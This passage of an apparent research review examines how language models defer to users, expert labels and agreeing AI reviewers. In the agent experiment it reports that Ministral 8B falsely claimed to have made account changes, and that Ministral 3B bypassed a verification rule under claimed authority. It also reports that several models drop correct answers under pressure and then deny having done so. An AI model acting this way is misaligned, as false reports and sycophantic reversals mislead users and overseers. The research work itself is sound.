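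Some experiments collect ratings instead of decisions and compare the average ratings of true and false claims. Higham and colleagues show that this difference is a poor measure of discernment. In their worked model of a seven-point scale, true and false items always lie one standard deviation apart, yet the difference in average ratings rises from 1.00 to 2.18 when raters use mostly the ends of the scale. They recommend plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off and taking the area under the curve, which does not depend on the scale values. The average advice ratings that Robinson and colleagues reported have the same weakness, so the gap between ratings of helpful and misleading advice is a poor measure of how well the models told them apart.

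### Seven models under pressure from users

Basta and colleagues used d′ and c to measure epistemic vigilance in seven models: GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. Each model answered about 1,860 questions, four times each, in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which all four answers agreed, then drew up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong for the first set and right for the second.

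The user's wording was the same in both sets and never included an argument. In some conversations the user just disagreed, and in others the user claimed expertise, from "I work in this field" to being a recognised authority on the subject. Some users repeated the demand up to five times. Others cited a textbook without reporting what it said. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

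In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of conversations in which the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one. The second is the percentage in which it accepted a correction.

| Model | Plain disagreement | Claimed authority | Citation | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3 / 40 | 5 / 56 | 14 / 70 | 21 / 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 / 46 | 7 / 61 | 14 / 67 | 25 / 83 |
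| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 / 79 | 82 / 92 | 97 / 93 | 93 / 96 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53 / 83 | 75 / 90 | 78 / 86 | 69 / 92 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56 / 84 | 66 / 88 | 81 / 91 | 69 / 91 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74 / 90 | 62 / 88 | 74 / 86 | 79 / 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 99 |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9, and Llama gave in to almost everyone. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so its problem was not general instability.

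A claim of authority mostly affected the GPT-6 models' bias. Luna's d′ was about the same as under plain disagreement (1.75 against 1.64), but its c fell from 0.92 to 0.60, so it accepted more corrections and more falsehoods. Citations lowered the threshold in five of the seven models, and in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models they also reduced d′. The citations should, if anything, have made the task easier, because a model that knew the real textbooks could have used them to spot the honest users.

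Stronger wording had little effect. Only Ministral 14B conceded more often as the statements became more forceful, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often. Afterwards the researchers asked each model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually said yes, but Ministral 8B denied it after 31% of its concessions to users who were wrong. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so that figure is less reliable than the others.

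A model that discriminates well may still not benefit from revising its answers. Suppose Luna starts with 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, a user challenges every answer, and the rates above hold. If the user simply disagrees, Luna loses 36 right answers and corrects 46 errors. If the user claims authority, it roughly breaks even. If the user offers citations, it loses 126 right answers and corrects 67 errors, so one of the two best models in the study would end up less accurate than if it had ignored the user.

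### Actions, and an instruction to demand evidence

The same researchers separately tested how models act as agents. Each model played a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Users without valid verification claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed with them, or repeated the request. Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had given up nearly all its right answers in the other test.

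The two smaller Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3B made the change in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the verified requests, and in 20% of them it falsely told the user that it had made the change.

The set-up probably explains much of the improvement. The agent had a clear rule and a system report that its instructions described as authoritative, so it didn't need to decide whether to believe the user. An operator could similarly tell the patch-merging agent to merge only when a test system reports that the original attack fails. However, all the scenarios came from one template, and many decisions have no authoritative report to rely on.

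Basta and colleagues also tested three models with an instruction that resembles part of Walton's list. It told the model to re-check its answer when the user insisted or claimed expertise, to change the answer only for an argument that held up, and to ask for reasons if the user gave none. Ministral 3B's concessions barely changed. Llama, faced with claimed authority, gave up 11% of its right answers instead of 97%, but accepted 38% of corrections instead of 99%. Luna gave up under 1% instead of 7% and accepted 32% instead of 61%. Only Llama's discrimination improved reliably over both a plain prompt and a general warning, and only for citations. Part of that gain may have arisen because Llama's starting rates were too close to 100% to measure well.

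So the instruction mainly made two of the models more reluctant, which can still be useful. With the instruction, Luna at 90% accuracy under claimed authority would lose 6 right answers and correct 32 errors, where before it broke even. But at 50% accuracy, the instruction would cut the net gain from about 270 answers to about 156. In the signal-detection model, accuracy is highest when c equals ln[a/(1 − a)]/d′, which is about 1.2 for Luna at 90%. Luna's c was 0.60 without the instruction and 1.40 with it.

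This was also a hard test for an instruction about evidence, because the scripted user never answered when a model asked for reasons, and the models could not look up the cited books. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model asks a critical question and gets no reply, but not how well the model would use a good answer.

The challengers in all these conversations were users, not AI systems, so applying the results to a specialist agent is an inference. Users told the model to change its answer, and a model trained to follow users' instructions may have obeyed without believing them. A specialist agent usually has no authority to instruct the model, which might make it less persuasive. But Shapira and colleagues found that models defer more to sources that look credible than to users' opinions.

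### What the numbers can miss

Hits and false alarms come from different questions, because a model can't be both right and wrong about the same one. The questions it gets wrong are probably harder, and it may be less confident in those answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yield more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggests low confidence as the reason. A model could therefore have a positive d′ without recognising any valid corrections. Basta and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only stable answers, but didn't eliminate it.

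One check is to see how often peers can push a model from one wrong answer to another. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 56.8% of initially wrong answers switched to the peers' answer when the peers agreed on a different wrong one, and 52–54% did when the peers agreed on the right one. The small models in the experiment seem to have followed the group whenever they were unsure, whether or not the group was right.

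Matched questions are another remedy. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when models think an action is warranted, using sets of four questions that need the same knowledge but have opposite answers. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one, and a dehumidifier does the reverse. A test of expert claims could use two versions of one patch, with and without the flaw, and have the specialist call both safe. Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

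Rates near 0 or 100% also make d′ hard to interpret. The value of z is infinite at exactly 0 or 100%, so researchers adjust the counts slightly, and the result can then depend on a handful of conversations. When a user only asked Luna to double-check, it switched to the target answer in none of the conversations where it had been right and in 3% of those where it had been wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.86, about the same as Ministral 14B's under plain disagreement, although Luna hardly changed any answers. Llama's d′ without the evidence instruction is uninformative for the same reason.

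The break-even rule avoids these statistical problems but treats every error as equally bad. If a harmful revision does k times as much harm as a beneficial one does good, the required ratio becomes k × a/(1 − a). With 90% accuracy and k = 5, the agent must revise wrong answers 45 times as often as right ones. A single k is too simple for the patch, because merging a dangerous patch and rejecting a sound one are both harmful revisions but may do very different amounts of harm. An operator would have to count the two separately and decide how many delayed repairs are as bad as one new security hole.

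## Questions about the source: expertise, field and honesty

Three of Walton's six questions are about whether the source is an expert, whether the claim belongs to its field, and whether the source is trustworthy. To answer these questions about a human adviser, people look at qualifications, work history and reputation. The patch-merging agent's only evidence is the words "security specialist" in its system prompt, and models often give such words too much weight.

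### What makes a model an expert?

A measured track record is better evidence of expertise than a label, because an operator can attach a label to any model. Suppose the specialist has reviewed 200 patches whose outcomes the operator now knows, and was right about 180 of them. Unlike the label alone, that record gives the agent a reason to expect the specialist to be right about the next patch, though it could still be wrong.

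In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman defined experts as people who have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about their field than most people do, and who can apply what they know to new questions. They must also meet some absolute standard, so the best-informed person in a field where everyone is ignorant is not an expert. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, but the definition works almost as well with "right answers" in place of "true beliefs". The ability to handle new questions matters especially for models, because a model can score well on a test whose answers were in its training text. If Goldman is right, a model's record of right answers is evidence of expertise, and an "expert" label is at best a sign that somebody has seen such evidence.

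The agent also needs the specialist to know something the agent doesn't. Two copies of one model have the same general knowledge, but if one has run the original attack against the patched program, the other should listen to it. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes explicit rules for how AI systems should weigh evidence, and one is to consider what access to the facts each source has from its position.

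It is harder to judge which fields a model is competent in than to judge this for a person. People's skills come in familiar combinations, so a surgeon who can repair a hernia almost certainly knows anatomy. Models' skills are less predictable. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes/no questions without any outside advice. The models got 88–90% right in reading comprehension and 89–96% in multi-step reasoning, but 62–87% in moral judgement, where the right answers are more debatable.

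In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), Phi-4-Reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning, got 70% of one set of medical exam questions right but only 36% of a set of algebra problems. The researchers took each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, without letting it write out its working, which probably hurt it most in algebra. A model's area of expertise therefore depends on its working conditions as well as the subject. For example, a reviewer that is reliable when it can run the code may be poor when it can only read it.

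An operator has to choose between more relevant past cases and a more precise estimate of the specialist's accuracy. The operator could define the field narrowly, for instance as fixes for memory errors in C programs, but then there are few past cases. If the specialist was right about 18 of 20 such fixes, its observed accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If it was right about 180 of 200 fixes of all kinds, the interval is 85% to 93%, but some of those fixes have little to do with the one under review.

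### What an expert label does to a decision

Tang and Lin designed their November 2026 audit to isolate the effect of calling an assistant a specialist. Each model first read a question with an excerpt meant to settle it, and answered yes or no. Of the 1,989 questions, 890 came from medical abstracts, 299 from scientific claims and 800 from contracts. The researchers then followed up on the same first answer in three separate ways. The first follow-up only asked the model to reconsider. The second added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third also described that assistant as specialised in the field. The assistant gave no reasons, so the third follow-up contained no more evidence about the question than the second.

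Five models answered the full set. The four newer models in the top half of the table answered 250 questions with somewhat different prompts, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Each arrow points from the result for anonymous disagreement to the result for expert disagreement.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Right answers reversed (%) | Wrong answers reversed (%) | Accuracy change after expert disagreement (points) |
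|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 18.5 → 14.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2 | 5.8 → 12.6 | 14.8 → 22.2 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0 | 4.0 → 7.1 | 16.0 → 16.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8 | 3.0 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 13.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 22.0 → 23.3 | 16.1 → 26.1 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 10.0 → 16.9 | 21.6 → 28.2 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 | 12.6 → 10.2 | 20.2 → 22.6 | −6.8 |
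| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 10.1 → 15.5 | 57.7 → 62.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 8.0 → 11.4 | 48.8 → 65.6 | −1.9 |

Only Opus 4.8 was selective enough to clear the break-even ratio. It corrected four wrong answers and spoiled three right ones. The newer models each got only about 25 questions wrong at first, so their figures for wrong answers are rough.

The expert label had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, which reversed 5.6% of its answers when simply reconsidering, 6.8% after anonymous disagreement and 13.6% after expert disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4 responded mostly to the disagreement itself. Anonymous disagreement raised its reversals from 5.6% to 21.1%, and the expert label added less than three percentage points. Removing the word "specialist" would therefore reduce reversals much more in Terra than in Sonnet 4.

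More reversals did not always mean lower accuracy. The label added about five points of reversals in both Llama and Mistral, but only Llama clearly lost accuracy, by 3.8 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often under the label and became 2.4 points more accurate. Sonnet 4's extra reversals all came from the contracts. On medicine and science alone, the label made Sonnet 4 reverse less and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points. The specialism always matched the question, so the audit doesn't test what happens when an expert speaks outside its field.

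Tang and Lin also added varying amounts of filler to make these prompts similar in length. The differences in filler could affect the results, and so could the mere presence of a description. When the only description was that the other assistant had answered in a separate session earlier that day, Terra reversed 10.0% of its answers, about halfway between the anonymous and expert figures.

In the cleanest comparison, which used no filler, the anonymous and the specialist assistant gave the same two-sentence argument, and only the sentence about specialism differed. The specialist label raised reversals by 4.8 points in GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 in Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the four newer models, the increases were between 1.2 and 2.4 points. None of these was statistically significant alone, but together they averaged 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.3. So the label has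 some effect of its own even in recent models, though a small one when there is an argument to read. Terra deferred most when there was no argument, as with the four-word verdict on the patch.

Models also responded to what the prompt claimed about the specialist's reliability. The table gives the percentage of all answers reversed.

| Model | Anonymous | Specialist who "may be wrong" | Specialist | Specialist with a track record |
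|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.8 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

The order is sensible but the amounts are odd. A warning that the assistant may be wrong adds almost no information, since that is true of any assistant, yet it lowered Sonnet 4's rate well below its rate for an anonymous source. A track record should count for much more than a title, but in three of the five models it added less than two points. The "record" was only an added sentence in the prompt saying that the assistant had answered similar questions correctly before. Models might respond differently to a record they could check.

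Finally, Tang and Lin tried an evidence gate, an instruction to change the answer only if the excerpt itself supports the change. When three older commercial models faced unexplained disagreement, the instruction cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76, while corrections rose slightly, from 39 to 45. It made the models more discerning, whereas a similar instruction in the experiments by Basta and colleagues made models generally reluctant to change their answers. The results may differ because Tang and Lin's models always had an excerpt to check.

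The gate helped less when the expert gave an argument. In the test without filler, it reduced Sonnet 4's harmful reversals from 24.7% to 20.2%, but the reduction in GPT-4o-mini could be chance, and neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor any of the four newer models changed significantly. In the version with filler, Opus 4.8 reversed more often with the gate (8.5%) than without it (3.6%). A plausible misreading of the excerpt probably looks like support from it, so the model passes its own check.

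Deferring to an expert label can be rational. If specialists are usually more accurate, the label is evidence, as Tang and Lin accept. But these models had already read a text that was meant to decide the question, and a title alone is a poor reason to read that text differently.

### Verified sources, professors and people

Other wording can have a much larger effect. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added one line to trivia questions, attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, abandoned 45–88% of the answers they had got right. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified" the most. A user claiming to be a domain expert usually had less influence than the verified source.

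They then examined the open models' internal activity, which at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers can find the average difference in these numbers between prompts with and without a wrong source, then subtract it to see how much the model's answer depends on it. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing this source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the equivalent pattern for users cut agreement with wrong users by 41.6 points and agreement with wrong sources by only 10.8. Shapira and colleagues, using a different method, had found more overlap between the two kinds of deference in older models. Both results can be right if the mechanisms partly overlap. Still, a developer who has trained a model not to flatter users can't assume that it will also resist a false "verified" result from a tool.

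Mammen and colleagues tested how 11 open-weight models respond to endorsements from people with different levels of expertise. The researchers added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B" to questions and varied the person's rank, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. With no endorsement, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right. Its accuracy rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one, which also made the model more confident. Oddly, a first-year student's endorsement of the right answer lowered accuracy by 13 points.

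The general pattern held across subjects, with exceptions. In algebra, Qwen-2.5-14B did better with a professor's wrong hint than with no hint, which suggests that the added line affected some models for reasons unrelated to rank. Mammen and colleagues also isolated the difference, inside the models, between answers written in the style of a professor and answers written in the style of a high-school pupil, with no titles in either. Subtracting this difference made models less vulnerable to misleading experts. If models treat an expert's style somewhat like an expert's title, a source can gain the benefit of the title by writing like an expert.

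Bajaj and Tiganj told four models, including Grok-3 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1, that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. When nine experts were wrong, the models followed them on 37% of reading questions, compared with 16% when the nine were other language models. Friends had about as little influence as the language models, so the experts' greater influence didn't come from being human. When one expert and one language model disagreed, models that changed their answer moved towards the expert 81–95% of the time. When a friend took the expert's place, most moved towards the language model.

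The experiment included no language models described as experts, so it can't separate distrust of AI from the effect of lacking an expert title. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but mostly bet on the algorithm when they had to choose. Operators therefore can't learn which sources a model will follow by asking it.

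A source's identity can also change ratings without affecting decisions. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that models rated the same text 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. In a separate test, all 34 models corrected every wrong answer under both labels, but the errors may have been too easy to correct for the test to reveal a difference.

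### A team leader is not an expert

Operators also give agents titles such as "team leader" or "manager". Walton and Marcin Koszowy distinguish an expert's authority, which rests on knowledge, from the authority of an office, which is a right to decide or give orders. A team leader's order to release a patch, for example, is not evidence that the patch is safe. A listener should check whether an office-holder has the power to decide the matter, and whether an expert is likely to be right about it.

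Models only partly distinguish specialists from office-holders. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had an agent called "General Public" and an agent in one of nine roles discuss which of two texts was better. GPT-4o moved further towards the views of specialists than towards those of a judge, foreman or manager. Choi and colleagues report the same tendency in DeepSeek R1, but their figures hardly support it. On one dataset, its agreement with both kinds of role rose by about 10 points after the opening turns. On the other, its agreement rose slightly more with the office-holders.

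The second experiment kept the conversation identical and changed only the second agent's title. When both GPT-4o agents were titled "General Public", the second agreed with the first agent's initial view 91% of the time on one dataset. As a "Judge", it agreed 54% of the time. So a title like "Judge" also makes the agent that holds it less willing to go along with others. Calling the reviewer a specialist may therefore make it defend a wrong verdict for longer. These discussions had no right answers, so they can't show whether this stubbornness helps or hurts accuracy.

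Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, paired agents of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher, or a lead and a junior developer. In all six models, the higher-status agent persuaded the other somewhat more often. With GPT-5, higher-status agents succeeded 18.2% of the time and lower-status agents 15.7%. Many of the pairs differ in expertise as well as rank, since a lead developer usually knows more than a junior one. High-status agents also spoke differently in most of the models, so the listener may have responded to better persuasion instead of rank. There was a similar gap when one agent asked another for something unsafe. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of such requests from higher-status agents and 5.2% from lower-status ones.

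### Bias, incentives and hidden aims

The trustworthiness question covers several ways a competent source can mislead. A reviewer may have a bias, such as a tendency to approve patches because nearly all the patches in its training data were good. It may also face an incentive: if a company charges for each approved patch and trains its reviewer on customer satisfaction, approvals will probably become too frequent without anybody intending it. Or the reviewer may have a hidden aim because an attacker has slipped instructions into its context. Only the hidden aim involves an attempt to deceive, but in all three cases the reviewer's claim that a patch is safe is weaker evidence than it appears.

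Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models allow for this. They compared the models with a theory of how a rational listener should treat advice. The theory assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's interests against its own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. Suppose that if a bad patch is merged, the agent's operator loses 10 units and the reviewer's owner gains 20. If the owner weighs both equally (λ = 0.5), the joint reward is 5, so recommending the patch is worthwhile. At λ = 0.8, the joint reward falls to −4 and recommending it is no longer worthwhile. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the recommendation, allowing for what the speaker could gain and how much the speaker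 cares about the listener.

In simple settings the models did fairly well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their estimates more after secretly seeing another player's answer than after receiving deliberate advice, and they trusted the other player more when the two shared a reward. Another test used product recommendations from people who had different relationships to the listener and received different payments. Models that answered directly matched the theory closely, with correlations above 0.78 (1 is a perfect match). Models trained to reason before answering did worse, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72.

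The skill largely disappeared in realistic material, with the correlation falling below 0.2 on 300 sponsored YouTube advertisements. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to other details distracting the models from the speaker's motives, and a prompt highlighting those motives helped substantially. Like the code-review results from Robinson and colleagues, this favours asking explicitly whether a source is trustworthy.

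A model may still judge the source too kindly. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attributed less self-interest and intent to harm to a whistleblower than people did, and more duty and concern for others. The models' internal signal for the malicious motives was already weak, while their stated ratings of the virtuous motives went beyond what their internal activity suggested. The scenario involved a person, so it is only indirect evidence about how models judge AI reviewers. But if the same tendency applies, a model that asks whether the specialist might want a bad patch merged will say "no" too easily.

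An incentive can also make a claim more credible. Loi argues that testimony against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight, provided that the speaker really made the statement and is really worse off for it. If the reviewer's owner earns money from approvals, a verdict of "unsafe" is stronger evidence than a verdict of "safe". To use this, the agent has to know who owns the reviewer and how the owner gets paid, and a system prompt rarely includes either.

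### Should a receiver presume that an AI source is reliable?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much trust strangers deserve. Thomas Reid held that people may believe what others tell them unless something counts against it, while David Hume thought testimony earns belief through experience of its reliability. The version of Walton's scheme in Carneades is closer to Reid on personal reliability, because untrustworthiness counts as an exception that the critic must prove. Applying the same presumption to AI specialists would require something like these premises:

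1. Sources that present themselves as experts are usually right within their field.
2. Falsely presenting oneself as an expert is costly, so mostly real experts do it.
3. Critics can find evidence of unreliability more easily than sources can prove that they are reliable.
4. A receiver that demands proof every time loses more than it gains.

Many AI sources are usually right on ordinary questions. That is enough reason to accept a claim when the receiver has no view of its own, but not when the receiver disagrees. Suppose the agent and the specialist each judge 90% of patches correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. The agent should defer only if it has reason to think the specialist is *more* accurate than itself on this kind of patch, and presuming that the specialist is generally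 reliable doesn't give it that reason.

The premise that a title is hard to get and risky to misuse fails almost completely for AI systems. A human doctor needs years of training and a licence, and can lose both reputation and livelihood by being wrong. The owner of an AI system can call it a "doctor" in a few words and, if it fails, relaunch it under another name. When good and bad sources can use a title equally easily, the title doesn't help tell them apart. If all available reviewers carry the title "specialist" and 60% of them are reliable, a reviewer with that title has a 60% chance of being reliable, the same as before the title was known.

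A title is better evidence of reliability if someone checked the reviewer before granting it. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers are reliable, and the operator gives the title "specialist" only to those that pass a test. If 90% of the reliable reviewers and 20% of the unreliable ones pass, 54 reliable and 8 unreliable reviewers receive the title, so a specialist has an 87% chance of being reliable. The title is informative here because of the test, so the agent needs to know that the test took place.

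The rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever has better access to the evidence favours a presumption for human experts but counts against one for AI sources. An agent may see only one message from an AI specialist, while the operator can often test the specialist on a hundred old patches in an afternoon. The results apply to every copy of the same version working under the same conditions, which no test of a human expert could achieve. It therefore seems reasonable to ask the operator for test results.

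An agent that turned down every unproven adviser would lose good advice along with the bad. But an agent can decline to presume expertise without rejecting the claim. It can test the advice first, or make a change that it can easily undo. If the advice is only a spelling correction, the agent may as well accept it.

So the burden of proof should differ from the one for human experts. A receiver should expect the source or its operator to support a claim of expertise with a record, at least when a mistake would be serious. For honesty, the burden depends more on where the source comes from. Within a system that one operator controls and monitors, a receiver can sensibly presume that a reviewer has no hidden aim until there is evidence of one. When an outside agent's owner profits from the answer, the owner should have to show that the agent is honest. Some trust is still needed, because a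 record is itself a report that an AI system may have written, so somebody must eventually compare the reviewer's verdicts with what happened to the patches.

### Judging the claim alone

A more radical proposal is to ignore the source entirely. An argument is equally sound whoever makes it, and most of the experiments on labels show models changing answers for no good reason. A false title could not mislead a model that looked only at the evidence. This approach would also avoid the hard questions about what expertise means for a machine.

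Loi calls this the Platonic approach and accepts it wherever the receiver can inspect everything that matters, as with a mathematical proof. AI systems can't do that for most of the claims they meet. "The patch is safe," for example, comes with no reasoning to assess, so a receiver that ignores the source has no reason to believe it. Such a receiver would also have to treat a reviewer with 500 correct verdicts the same as one that has never been right. For mixed cases, Loi therefore recommends that the receiver judge the logic and any evidence it can check without regard to the source, and consider the source only for the parts it has to take on trust.

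That division is hard to maintain. In a preregistered study that Loi describes, GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72 with the same attributions. A general preference for one group would have produced a similar gap on both arguments. Loi attributes the lower national-security score to the model's doubt that an anti-war group would make such an argument. The model's written evaluations fit this explanation, though they may not reflect what actually produced the scores.

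Operators could enforce the division by hiding the source at first. The agent would examine the patch and the specialist's reasons without knowing who wrote them, record its judgement, and only then learn the specialist's identity and record. It would use that information only to assess claims it could not check, such as the specialist's report that it ran the original attack. An expert style can still influence a model when no name is attached. The method also works only if the specialist gives reasons. If the whole message is "the patch is safe", the agent has nothing to judge in the first step and must rely entirely on the specialist's record.

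## The consistency question: when several AI systems agree

Walton's consistency question is whether a claim agrees with what other experts assert. An operator who doesn't want to rely on one security specialist might add two more reviewers. If all three tell the patch-merging agent that the patch is safe, the agent has to decide how much more to believe them than it would believe one.

Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, whether the patch is safe or dangerous, and the agent starts out thinking the two equally likely. A reviewer is then four times as likely to say "safe" about a safe patch as about a dangerous one, so one "safe" verdict moves the odds from even to 4 to 1. If three reviewers independently say "safe", the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a 98.5% chance that the patch is safe. If the second and third reviewers copied the first, the agent may read the same three messages,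 but the odds stay at 4 to 1, an 80% chance.

### When a second opinion counts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares experts who copy one another to a guru with slavish followers, and to a rumour that someone hears from four people who all got it from the same place. Let H be the claim, and X and Y two experts who both assert it. Their agreement multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)].

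The first bracket measures the evidence from X's verdict alone, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y always agrees with X, the second bracket is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y endorses 80% of X's verdicts at random, because it is just as likely to endorse a false verdict as a true one. Y's agreement supports X's verdict only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y endorses 90% of X's correct "safe" verdicts and 30% of the incorrect ones, the second bracket is 3, and the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1.

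A second AI system can reach its view independently of the first, like a second eyewitness. It can also consider the first system's reasons and look for objections that the first system missed. So a reviewer that reads a specialist's report before giving its own verdict may still add information, provided it would sometimes catch a mistake.

Some philosophers argue that dependent opinions can still count as evidence. Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting how many experts agree is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that someone who checks a source's reliability before copying it gives others a reason to trust that source. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* accounts for such cases by asking whether the agreement was predictable. If learning X's verdict lets an observer predict Y's with certainty,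 the two verdicts together count as only one. A copier who might have refused to copy is not fully predictable, so the copier's verdict adds at least some evidence. The test also suits AI reviewers, because an operator can run two of them on old patches and see how well one predicts the other's mistakes.

Barnett imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of people use their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because there are only two methods. A million copies of one AI model are much like the millions who use the strut.

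The comparison isn't perfect, since Barnett assumes nobody misapplies a method, and models sometimes make random mistakes. Running a model again can catch a random mistake, but not one it makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, by then an old model, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

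*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) distinguishes deciding alone from having a different perspective. Ten identical experts who decide alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. An operator can easily make AI reviewers decide alone by hiding their messages from one another, but giving them different perspectives is much harder.

### How alike are the mistakes?

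Reviewers that can't see each other's messages may still share a base model. Even models from different companies learn from much the same public text. If that text often recommends an unsafe way of handling passwords, several models may approve a patch that uses it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Chen would have expected about 2.3%, based on how often pairs of models failed together. Voting cannot help with these problems, because none of the models has the right answer. However, the 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. The models may also have given different wrong answers, and that disagreement would at least have warned an observer.

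Mistakes are more dangerous when all the models make them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

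Kohli also converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation r,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

Here the correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the number of equivalent votes to 1.9.

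The test counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement with people. Such disagreement can't explain all of the error, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a separate task with definite answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes models err together, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Those baselines are rather low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same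 company or had the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither.

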